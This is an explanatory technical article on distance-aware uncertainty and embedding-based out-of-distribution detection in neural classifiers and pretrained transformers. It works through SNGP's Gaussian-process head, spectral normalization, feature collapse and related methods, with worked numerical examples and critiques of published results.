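# Distance-aware uncertainty and embedding-based novelty detection in pretrained transformers and language models

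## What is distance-aware uncertainty, and why would one want it?

A machine-learning model has distance-aware uncertainty if it becomes less confident in its output as inputs get further from its training examples. Researchers study this property mainly in classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. Embedding-based novelty detection is a closely related method that directly measures how far an input is from known examples, using the model's internal vector representations of text instead of the classifier's confidence. Both are used to flag inputs on which the training data has little bearing, so that software can decline to answer or hand the case to a person.

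*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot for weather queries. Users can type anything into it. If its classifier has only weather categories, such as forecasts and storm warnings, it will assign a request for a bank transfer to one of them, possibly with a stated confidence of 99%.

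### From text to a probability

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens. The vector for a token or a whole text at a given layer is called its embedding. BERT-base, a 2018 Google model used in much of this research, has twelve layers and embeddings of 768 numbers.

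Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a large body of general text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples for one task, such as sentences labelled with the service each one requests. A classifier also needs an output layer, which turns the final embedding into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so that logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, is the usual measure of confidence. Because the probabilities of the known classes always add up to one, the classifier cannot assign any probability to the input belonging to none of them.

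### Unfamiliar inputs, and how to score a detector

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the examples from which one measures distance. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD). Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, stress that the reference set here is the data for the task at hand, not the pretraining corpus. A text can therefore be OOD for a classifier even if the pretraining corpus contained thousands of similar texts.

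OOD inputs can differ from the reference set in several ways. In a domain shift, the new text comes from another source or genre, as when a classifier of newsgroup posts receives film reviews. In a same-domain shift, the source stays the same but the classes are new. Uppaal and colleagues built such a case by splitting one collection of news items into two sets of topics and treating one set as unknown. A detector can catch a domain shift from style alone, but it has to rely on content to catch a same-domain shift. A domain shift can also keep the same classes, as when a sentiment classifier trained on one set of film reviews receives another set that is written differently but has the same positive and negative labels.

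Four metrics recur in this literature.

- **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- **AUPR** is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged inputs that deserve the flag) against recall (the share of deserving inputs that get it). It depends on how common the flagged group is in the test data.
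- **FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that slip through when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better.
- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. A bin with a fifth of the predictions, average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8 adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

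Detection metrics can give very different impressions of the same detector. In one test by Uppaal and colleagues, with a fine-tuned model and two sets of film reviews, a nearest-neighbour detector reached an AUROC of 0.865, which looks good, but its FPR95 was 0.741, meaning that it accepted about three quarters of the OOD reviews as in-distribution. Its AUPR was 0.994 with in-distribution texts as the target and 0.147 with OOD texts as the target, a gap that arises when OOD texts are rare in the test data.

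ECE does not measure distance awareness, so a low value is no evidence of it. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that ECE depends on the choice of bins, and that rescaling a trained model's confidence improves calibration on familiar data without making the model more robust to OOD inputs.

### Why an ordinary output layer is confident far from its data

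The standard output layer is linear, so the logit for class k is the dot product of the embedding h(x) with a vector β learned for that class. Two classes have equal logits along a flat boundary, and the difference between their logits grows in proportion to the distance from that boundary. Confidence therefore depends on how far an embedding is from the boundary, and the formula does not use the positions of the training examples. With two classes, a logit difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. An embedding five times as far from the boundary on the same side has a difference of 10 and a confidence of 0.99995, whether or not any training example is nearby.

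Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From there, each logit changes at a fixed rate. Except in rare cases these rates differ, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the rest widens without limit, and the top probability tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a constant slows this but does not prevent it. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which add up bumps centred on the training points, give close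 to uniform predictions far from all those points, because every bump is near zero there and the logits are nearly equal.

The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues point out. It applies even less directly to transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear and their normalization steps limit the size of embeddings. For language models, the theorem illustrates a mechanism but does not predict near-certainty on any particular input.

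Averaging several networks does not remove the problem. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the longer journal version of the 2020 paper, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) trained an ensemble of ten networks to separate two flat oval clusters of points in the plane. The ensemble's uncertainty was high only near the boundary between the ovals. It was low for a third cluster far from both, because all ten networks had linear output layers and shared the same fault. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for each prediction, which is largely why these researchers wanted a single-network remedy.

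### Feature collapse

Replacing the output layer is not enough if the embeddings have already lost the relevant information. In feature collapse, a term from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same embedding. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes this to the fact that classifiers can discard much of their input and still predict the training labels well. The weather classifier has to separate rain from wind, but no training example requires it to separate weather from banking, so its loss does not penalize losing that difference.

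van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, drew the effect in two dimensions. They trained a network on two round clusters of points and then fed it a grid of unrelated points. The network squeezed the whole plane onto something close to a single line, and a point that had lain in empty space ended up on top of one of the classes. After that, no measure of distance on the embeddings could recover its novelty.

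They also found that deep kernel learning makes collapse worse. In this method, a network produces embeddings and a Gaussian process (a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data) makes predictions from them. The training objective penalizes the log determinant of the matrix of similarities between embeddings. This determinant shrinks as the embeddings line up, so the optimizer can lower the penalty by collapsing them.

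van Amersfoort and colleagues then tested two such models, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, on photographs of house numbers. Without a constraint against collapse, one reached an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, and the other 0.876. With the constraint they reached 0.959 and 0.958. The comparison is less clean than it looks, because the constrained models also had a different and more accurate architecture (a Wide ResNet in place of a VGG-19), so some of the gain may come from there. A score of 0.498 alongside 93.6% classification accuracy still makes the main point: high accuracy on known classes is compatible with no ability at all to recognize foreign input. The problem remains current. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still presents feature collapse as a challenge for anyone who wants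 uncertainty estimates from a single network.

### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A classifier can be uncertain for two different reasons. One is that the input is ambiguous. "Will I need a coat tomorrow?" could be a question about rain or about temperature, and two annotators might well label it differently. The literature calls this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. The other is that the training data does not cover the input. "Send fifty pounds to my sister" is clear, but no training example bears on it. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a few hundred labelled banking requests would reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and features one chooses.

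In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested ambiguity and novelty separately. They trained classifiers on a mix of ordinary handwritten digits and digits that could pass for more than one number, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out, separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. On clothing it took arbitrary values, and networks trained on the same data could disagree entirely about the same picture. Feature density, meaning how thickly the training embeddings lie around an input, separated clothing from digits in a network with constraints against collapse, but it could not tell clear digits from ambiguous ones.

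Detecting both kinds of doubt therefore requires two measurements. Liu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in their 2022 paper. Distance to the decision boundary is suitable when test inputs resemble the training data and the aim is to find ambiguous cases. Distance to the training data is better when inputs might not resemble that data and errors have serious consequences.

### The minimax argument

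The argument for distance awareness so far has been that ordinary classifiers behave badly without it. In 2020, Liu and colleagues gave a more principled argument that treats uncertainty estimation as a game against nature.

1. Divide all possible inputs into an in-distribution region, where the training data comes from, and the rest. Suppose that the model has learned the correct label probabilities inside the region. Outside it, training data says nothing about the labels.
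2. Choose a strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. ECE does not qualify, since a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated.
3. Outside the region, let an adversary choose the true label probabilities after seeing the prediction, so as to make the penalty as large as possible.
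4. Find the prediction with the smallest worst-case penalty. Inside the region it is the learned prediction. Outside, it is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability.

The Brier score makes the last step easy to check. It is the sum, over classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). With three classes A, B and C:

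| Prediction for A, B, C | Penalty if A is true | If B is true | If C is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.015 | 1.715 | 1.715 |

The confident prediction in the bottom row receives a very low penalty if A is true, so the adversary never makes A true. In general, the adversary picks the class with the lowest predicted probability, q, and the penalty is 1 − 2q plus the sum of the squared probabilities. With three classes, q is at most 1/3 and the sum of squares is at least 1/3, so the worst-case penalty is at least 1 − 2/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.667. Only the uniform prediction achieves this minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that the uniform prediction also minimizes the worst-case penalty for a wider family of scoring rules, including the common logarithmic score.

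When it is uncertain whether an input belongs to the in-distribution region, the solution is a weighted mixture:

prediction = P(inside) × learned prediction + P(outside) × uniform prediction

If the learned prediction is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the probability that the input lies inside the training domain is 0.4, mixing the prediction with a uniform distribution gives (0.56, 0.22, 0.22). Confidence falls smoothly as that probability decreases.

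The algebra is correct, but assuming an adversary is pessimistic. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the uniform guess is conservative, because it rests on the assumption that the truth always lies as far as possible from the prediction and that the classes have nothing in common, as when one type of cancer requires a completely different treatment from another. They note that a non-uniform prediction is still sensible when a classifier trained on trucks is shown an unseen pickup truck. Under the penalties in the table, the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has a lower expected penalty than the uniform one whenever A is true more than about 62% of the time, so the minimax answer discards useful information if old labels apply to new inputs that often.

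Scoring rules also fit the chatbot example poorly, because a request for a bank transfer has no true label among the weather categories to score a prediction against. In that case, a uniform output is useful only as a signal to abstain.

### Distance awareness and its two conditions

The mixture requires an estimate of whether an input lies inside the familiar region. From this, Liu and colleagues infer that a model needs a good measure of distance from its training data, and they call distance awareness a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates. Their proof shows only that the optimal prediction depends on the probability that the input is inside that region. Distance is a natural way to estimate that probability, but a density model or a detector trained on known outliers could also provide it.

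In their definition, a model is distance-aware if some summary of its predicted probabilities, such as their entropy or variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, training data))

where v is a function that only ever rises and d is the average distance from x to the training examples. The average causes trouble if one takes it literally. Put half the training data at 0 on a line and half at 10. The average distance is 5 from either cluster and also 5 from the empty midpoint. With the squared distance of the 2020 version, the midpoint even counts as closer to the data (25) than the clusters themselves do (50). The Gaussian process that the authors offer as their model case would be highly uncertain at the midpoint, which is the sensible behaviour and violates the formula. What the method builders want in practice is uncertainty that rises with distance from the nearest training examples.

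A classifier consists of a hidden mapping h, from input to embedding, and an output layer g, from embedding to logits. Distance awareness places one requirement on each part.

- The output layer must be distance-aware: its uncertainty must grow with distance between embeddings. A Gaussian-process (GP) head, an output layer that returns a variance along with each logit, has this property.
- The hidden mapping must preserve distance, so that inputs far apart have embeddings far apart.

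Distance-aware uncertainty requires both embeddings that preserve meaningful distances between inputs and an output layer that uses those distances. If the hidden layers collapse the embeddings, the distances a Gaussian process (GP) head measures are no longer meaningful. A linear output layer ignores distance even when the embeddings preserve it. Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), combines a GP head with a limit on the hidden layers' weights.

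The requirement on the hidden mapping has an exact form, the bi-Lipschitz condition. For every pair of inputs there must be fixed constants, 0 < L₁ < L₂, such that

L₁ × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x₁, x₂)

where the same two constants serve for all pairs. If L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 2, inputs 4 units apart must have embeddings between 2 and 8 units apart. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound prevents a trivial change in the input from throwing the embedding across the space, which Mukhoti and colleagues connect with better generalization and robustness.

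### Which distance between texts?

All of this assumes a meaningful distance d between inputs. For language, Liu and colleagues want d to reflect similarity of meaning, for which nobody has an exact formula. Constraints on a network's weights can control only surface distance, the difference between the numbers that enter the network. Surface distance often doesn't match difference in meaning. "The ticket is refundable" and "The ticket is not refundable" differ by one token but mean opposite things, while "Can I get my money back?" and "Is a refund possible?" share no words but mean the same thing.

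The 2022 paper answers that semantic distance is a distorted version of surface distance, so bounds that hold for surface distance also hold for semantic distance in a weaker form. (The ratio that measures the distortion is inverted in the printed definition, but the intended argument is clear.) Suppose that the bi-Lipschitz condition holds for surface distance, and that inserting "not" changes the meaning r times as much as it changes the surface. The distance between the embeddings is then at least L₁/r times the semantic distance. With L₁ = 0.5 and r = 20, this factor is 0.025. The embeddings cannot coincide, but they may lie very close together, and the bound is weakest where a small edit changes the meaning most.

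Paraphrases stretch the upper bound in the same way, to L₂ × r, where r is now the surface distance divided by the semantic distance. If two sentences have exactly the same meaning, the semantic distance is zero and no finite constant satisfies the bound. The lower bound on surface distance also forces their embeddings apart, preserving a difference that a good representation of meaning would remove. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes how this affects methods that estimate a model's uncertainty as the average distance between several sampled answers. Answers that agree in meaning but differ in wording can have distant embeddings, which these methods then count as disagreement. The paper proposes grouping answers by meaning before measuring distances.

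The remaining guarantee rules out only total collapse, and its constants vary from one pair of texts to the next. Nobody can compute those constants without already knowing the semantic distance. Liu and colleagues themselves call the guarantee looser than what other techniques can provide, because it treats every direction of change alike. They note that pretraining instead gives a model prior information about which texts are similar, learned from a large external corpus.

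## How does a Gaussian-process output head with spectral normalization work?

SNGP gives an ordinary classifier a GP head and limits the weights of its hidden layers. Training still uses gradient descent, and each prediction still takes one pass through the network.

### Why the variance of a Gaussian process rises away from the data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before it has any data, it treats the function's values at any set of points as jointly normal, with mean zero and covariances given by a kernel. Liu and colleagues use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which for two embeddings h and h′ is

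k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

The correlation between function values at two embeddings is near 1 when the embeddings are close and near 0 when they are far apart, so a training example is informative only about embeddings near it. Given a single noise-free example with value y, the prediction at another embedding has mean k × y and variance 1 − k², where k is the correlation between the function values at the two embeddings.

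| Distance from the example | Kernel k | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9999 |

With N examples the formulas become

mean = k\*ᵀ (K + τI)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k\*ᵀ (K + τI)⁻¹ k\*

where K holds the kernel values between training examples, k\* holds those between the new input and each training example, and τ is the noise variance. Far from all the data, every entry of k\* approaches zero, so the mean returns to zero and the variance to its maximum. In a classifier, logits of zero give the uniform prediction that the minimax argument recommends.

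The variance also levels off quickly, reaching 99.99% of its maximum at distance 3, so it can't distinguish a fairly unusual input from an extremely unusual one. SNGP's default length-scale of 2 doubles the distances in the table but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

An exact Gaussian process is impractical here because inverting K takes on the order of N³ operations, about 3.4 trillion for 15,000 examples, and would have to be repeated as the embeddings change during training. The formulas also assume normally distributed noise, which class labels lack, so they don't give an exact solution for classification.

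### Random features replace the large matrix

SNGP avoids the N × N matrix by turning each embedding into a vector of D cosines:

Φ(h) = √(2/D) × cos(Wh + b)

The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed after this single draw. Liu and colleagues use D = 1,024 in most experiments and 2,048 with BERT.

A trigonometric identity explains why this works. If u and u′ are the projections of two embeddings onto one row of W, then

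2 cos(u + b) cos(u′ + b) = cos(u − u′) + cos(u + u′ + 2b)

The last term averages to zero over random values of b, and the average of cos(u − u′) over normally distributed rows is exactly the RBF kernel. The dot product of Φ(h) and Φ(h′) averages D such terms, so it estimates k(h, h′). For two distant embeddings, whose true kernel value is 0, the typical error is about 1/√D, which is about 0.03 with 1,024 features.

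The logit for class k is then Φ(h)ᵀβₖ, a linear layer on top of the cosines, and βₖ is the only part of the head that training adjusts. The kernel amplitude scales the features and therefore the variance.

Cosines do not fade with distance, however, so logits shrink far from the data only because positive and negative terms cancel, and they cancel imperfectly. On a one-dimensional regression problem, Liu and colleagues found that the random-feature version tracked an exact Gaussian process closely, apart from some periodic ripples. With D random features, the model also has only D independent directions in which it can be uncertain, and a large, varied training set can cover most of them. Gillis and Trappenberg list dependence on the number of features among SNGP's disadvantages, though Liu and colleagues report little sensitivity to this number and recommend between 512 and 2,048 features.

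### The Laplace approximation supplies a variance

Training produces a single best set of output weights. The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around it and takes the spread from the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data determine that weight closely and its variance is small. For two classes, the inverse of the covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, is

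A = sI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the training examples, pᵢ is the model's predicted probability for example i, and s is a small constant, the ridge, that keeps A invertible. The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Train the hidden layers and the output weights together with the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. During the last epoch (the last pass through the training data), add each example's term to A. This takes about D² operations per example.
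3. Invert A once, at a cost of about D³ operations, or one billion for 1,024 features.
4. For a new input, compute the mean logits Φ(x)ᵀβₖ, at D multiplications per class, and the variance Φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹Φ(x), at about D².

With 1,024 features, D² is about a million operations, which is small beside a pass through a network the size of BERT.

Strictly, the hidden layers should stay fixed during step 2, because A describes the features of one network. Liu and colleagues kept training them and saw no significant effect, probably because the embeddings had already stabilized. The code in TensorFlow's tutorial *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP* resets A at the start of every epoch, so that only terms from the latest pass remain.

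For large datasets, the matrix can also be updated with a moving average, which keeps 99.9% of the old matrix at each step and adds 0.1% of the new batch's terms. In the form Liu and colleagues gave in 2020, the matrix approaches the contribution of an average batch instead of the sum over the whole dataset. This changes the scale of the variances, so the kernel amplitude has to be adjusted to compensate.

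With more than two classes, each class needs its own precision matrix. For 150 classes and 2,048 features, these would take up about 2.5 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. The experiments therefore use one shared matrix in which pᵢ is the probability of the top class. The top class always has a value of p(1 − p) at least as large as any other class, so the shared precision is the largest and the shared variance the smallest. The shared covariance is therefore a lower bound on the class-specific ones, not an upper bound as Liu and colleagues describe it, and using it makes the model more confident than the class-by-class calculation would.

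### From a variance to a probability

The head now returns a normal distribution over each logit, and a classifier needs probabilities. The correct probability is the average of the softmax over that distribution, which has no closed formula. In 2020 Liu and colleagues averaged ten random draws of the logits, which is cheap because the draws involve only the last layer. The 2022 version uses a mean-field approximation instead:

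probabilities = softmax( logits / √(1 + (π/8) × variance) )

The constant comes from the two-class case, where the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function. The sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative normal curve. Averaging the cumulative normal curve over a normally distributed logit gives exactly the same result as dividing the logit's mean by √(1 + variance) and then applying the curve. Adapting this formula to the sigmoid by matching the two curves' slopes at zero multiplies the variance by π/8, about 0.393.

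Suppose two classes have logits 4 apart. With zero variance, the confidence is 98.2%. With a variance of 10, the divisor is √(1 + 3.93) ≈ 2.22, so the gap shrinks to 1.80 and the confidence falls to about 86%. With a variance of 100, the confidence falls to 65%. The correction softens the probabilities by an amount that depends on the input, but it never changes which class comes first, because all the classes share one variance.

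Liu and colleagues found that sampling and the mean-field formula performed about equally well. In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) replaced the softmax with a sigmoid or cumulative normal function applied to each logit, then divided the results by their total. The average of each transformed logit then has an exact formula or an accurate approximation. They tested this on several methods, including SNGP, and report better uncertainty estimates on standard image datasets than softmax sampling gives.

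The kernel amplitude affects calibration more than the choice between these formulas does. Liu and colleagues select it on held-out data, because a network that has overfitted gives unreliable variance estimates on its own training set. Their chosen values range from 20 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, to 0.001 for gene sequences. Because this tuning sets the scale of the variance, a variance of 10 can mean different things in different models. The Gaussian process determines only how the variance compares between inputs.

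They also found that the amplitude had little effect on OOD detection, and suggest that this is because multiplying all variances by a constant preserves their order. However, it can change the order of the corrected confidences. For example, an input with a logit gap of 4 and a variance of 10 has a corrected confidence of 86%, while one with a gap of 2 and a variance of 1 has a corrected confidence of 84%. Multiplying both variances by ten lowers these confidences to 65% and 71%, which reverses their order.

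### Examples that the model is sure of barely count

The weight p(1 − p) in the precision matrix is 0.25 for a training example the model predicts at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so one example at 50% counts as much as about 250 at 99.9%. This follows from the logistic loss. Once a prediction is nearly certain, a small change in the model's weights barely alters the loss, so the example is evidence that the logit is large but not of how large it is.

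That is reasonable as a statement about the output weights, but awkward if the variance is supposed to measure how familiar an input is. If 100 training examples have the same feature vector, of length 1, the variance there is 1 / (s + 100 p(1 − p)).

| Confidence on the 100 examples | Variance with s = 1 | Variance with s = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
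| 99.9% | 0.91 | 9.9 |
| 99.99% | 0.99 | 91 |
| No examples in this direction | 1 | 1,000 |

The choice of ridge can determine whether the variance distinguishes familiar inputs from new ones. With a ridge of 1 and confidence of 99.99%, a densely covered spot has almost the same variance as a direction with no data. With a ridge of 0.001, the default that Liu and colleagues give for the moving average, the direction with no data has eleven times the variance of the covered spot.

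A fine-tuned classifier often fits its few thousand training examples almost perfectly, so this problem is realistic. The few ambiguous or mislabelled examples then dominate the precision matrix. Variance is lowest around them, and it can be nearly as high in the middle of a well-learned class as in regions with no data. Tuning the amplitude cannot fix this, because it multiplies every variance by the same factor. The mean logits partly compensate, since they are large in the middle of a class and should be small far from the data. The final confidence may therefore still be higher in the middle of a class than far from the data, but much of that difference would come from the mean, while the theory attributes it to the variance.

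The evidence on this point is indirect. In 2020, Liu and colleagues plotted the variance for two toy problems in the plane, using networks that classified almost every test point correctly. The variance was low on the training data and high elsewhere, much as in an exact Gaussian process, so the weighting had not erased the contrast there. But a network can reach near-perfect accuracy with probabilities of 95%, at which the weights are still substantial. Their main image results in 2022 use the maximum softmax probability, which depends on both the mean and the variance, so those results cannot separate the two effects on detection. A clean test would keep a trained network, set every weight to 1, as in the regression formula, and compare how well the weighted and unweighted variances detect OOD inputs.

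### Spectral normalization

To keep the hidden layers from collapsing distances, SNGP relies on residual blocks, which add a learned change to their input:

output = x + g(x)

Suppose that, for any two inputs a distance d apart, the changes g makes differ by at most αd, with α below 1. By the triangle inequality, the block's outputs are then between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart, which is the bi-Lipschitz condition for one block. Because g is limited only from above, the lower bound depends on the skip connection, which carries x forward unchanged. In a network without skip connections, limiting the weights from above would not prevent feature collapse, since a matrix of zeros satisfies any such limit.

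To bound g, it is enough to bound the spectral norm of its weight matrix, because common activation functions such as ReLU add no stretching. The spectral norm is the matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. Computing it exactly at every training step would be slow, so SNGP estimates it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and rescales the result to length 1. This turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other alone, a vector halfway between the axes gives successive estimates of 2.24, 2.86 and 2.98. Liu and colleagues found that one iteration per training step was enough.

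If the estimate λ exceeds a chosen bound c, the program replaces the matrix W with cW/λ; otherwise it leaves W unchanged. With λ = 3 and c = 0.95, every weight shrinks to about 32% of its value. A very small c pushes each block towards copying its input, which limits what the network can learn, while a large c removes the lower limit on distances. Liu and colleagues recommend the smallest bound that preserves the original model's accuracy.

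The formal guarantee is weak in deep networks because the limits for each block multiply. With twelve blocks and α = 0.95, distances can be scaled by anything from 0.05¹², about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, to about 3,000. With α = 0.1, the range would narrow to 0.28 to 3.1, but the blocks could then change their inputs very little. Liu and colleagues say that strict preservation is impossible when the embedding has fewer dimensions than the input, and probably undesirable.

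The theorem does not apply as stated to their image experiments, because they set c to 6. They used 10 for gene sequences and 0.95 for BERT. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the input, lost accuracy under tighter bounds, and the procedure controls the true norm of these layers only loosely.

The AUROCs below come from their ablations, which show what each part contributes. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers. For networks trained on gene sequences from ten classes of bacteria, the OOD inputs were sequences from 60 other bacterial classes.

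| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Bacteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.799 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| GP head only | 0.964 | 0.835 | 0.654 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.672 |

On photographs, the GP head accounts for nearly all of the gain. Spectral normalization makes no difference by itself, and adding it to the head on CIFAR-100 gains another 0.011, which is less than the variation of about 0.02 between training runs. On gene sequences, both parts help a little. The clearest evidence for spectral normalization comes from two toy problems, where a GP head without it still produced uncertainty that followed the decision boundary. These results don't establish that distance preservation explains SNGP's performance on realistic data.

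### Three related methods

Other single-pass methods combine a constraint on the hidden layers with a different measure of distance.

| Method | Constraint on the hidden layers | What sits on top | Measure of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process with random features | Corrected softmax or the variance |
| DUQ, deterministic uncertainty quantification | Gradient penalty | One learned centre per class | Distance to the nearest centre |
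| DUE, deterministic uncertainty estimation | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process with inducing points | Softmax entropy |
| DDU, deep deterministic uncertainty | Spectral normalization | Ordinary softmax, plus one normal distribution per class fitted to the embeddings | Density for novelty, softmax entropy for ambiguity |

DUQ's gradient penalty increases the training loss whenever the output responds too little or too much to a change in the input. It targets the network's sensitivity more directly than a bound on the weights does, but it requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues found that it could also make deep residual networks unstable. When they combined it with a GP head, the combination scored 0.777 on the CIFAR-100 test above, lower than the ordinary network.

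Van Amersfoort and colleagues built DUE to stop collapse in deep kernel learning, and they report that it needs no separate pretraining stage and takes no longer to train than a softmax model. DUE summarizes the training set with inducing points, a modest number of learned locations in embedding space. In the regression test by Liu and colleagues, however, predictions from a Gaussian process of this kind depended on where the inducing points lay and did not return to zero away from the data. Liu and colleagues add that a newer formulation may fix this.

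DDU changes the classifier least because it fits its densities after training. It weights every training embedding equally when fitting them, however confident the classifier is, so it avoids the p(1 − p) problem.

Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ, DUE and DDU "high" for OOD detection and SNGP "medium to high". This ranking deserves little weight because the ratings have only three levels and are based mainly on two papers that used different experimental conditions, the DDU paper for the first three methods and the SNGP paper for SNGP.

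### Does the uncertainty track errors?

A detector that recognizes novel inputs well may not predict a classifier's mistakes well. For example, a slightly blurred photograph differs from the training data, but the classifier may still label it correctly. Postels, Segu and colleagues argue in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a detector can find OOD inputs without taking the classifier into account. They therefore also examined calibration, which they define as how well uncertainty tracks a model's performance as its inputs gradually change.

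One study tested DUQ, SNGP and DDU, along with methods that preserve information in other ways, such as training the network to reconstruct its input from its embeddings. It also included deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several passes with different units switched off at random. The tasks were image classification with increasingly corrupted pictures and semantic segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel of a street scene. The segmentation tests used artificially corrupted photographs and more realistic changes of conditions in a driving simulator.

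The single-pass methods handled the larger tasks and detected OOD inputs well, but many were poorly calibrated under these shifts. For some of the constraints, regularization strength was only weakly related to detection or calibration. If preserving distances were what made these methods work, changing the strength of the constraint should have had a clearer effect.

Liu and colleagues report results that look much better. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.258 for an ordinary network, 0.146 for a ten-network ensemble and 0.060 for SNGP. Both findings can be right because they concern different quantities. A model can do well on ECE by lowering its confidence by about the right amount overall, whereas Postels and colleagues required the uncertainty to vary with performance. Their test is also more independent, but it used only images, so we can't tell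 from it how the methods behave on text.

### One representation

SNGP's variance reflects uncertainty about the output weights only. The hidden layers have fixed weights after training, and the method treats their embeddings as given, even if those embeddings have collapsed.

Deep ensembles address uncertainty about the representation by training several networks from different random starting points. The networks learn different representations, and their disagreement indicates how much a prediction depends on which representation training happened to reach. SNGP does not average over representations, but it can be combined with ensembling. When Liu and colleagues averaged ten SNGP models, the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 0.099 for one model to 0.042, compared with 0.092 for an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. Detection of house numbers improved only from 0.960 to 0.967,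 and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.846 to 0.838. The SNGP ensemble requires ten passes for every prediction.

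## Can a transformer be made to preserve distances?

A GP head can only use differences between inputs that the hidden layers preserve. The argument that SNGP's hidden layers preserve them relies on a theorem about residual networks, and Liu and colleagues present the method as suitable for transformers, which also have residual connections. But the theorem's assumptions fit a transformer poorly, and the BERT version of SNGP does not constrain the transformer layers.

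### What the theorem permits

The theorem extends the bounds for a single residual block, x + g(x), to a stack of n blocks. If every learned branch g is α-Lipschitz (its output never changes by more than α times the change in its input) with α below 1, then for any two inputs

(1 − α)ⁿ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ × d(x, x′)

The 2022 paper states the theorem for α ≤ 1, but the 2020 proof requires α < 1. At α = 1, the branch can be g(x) = −x, which is 1-Lipschitz and cancels the skip connection, so every input maps to zero.

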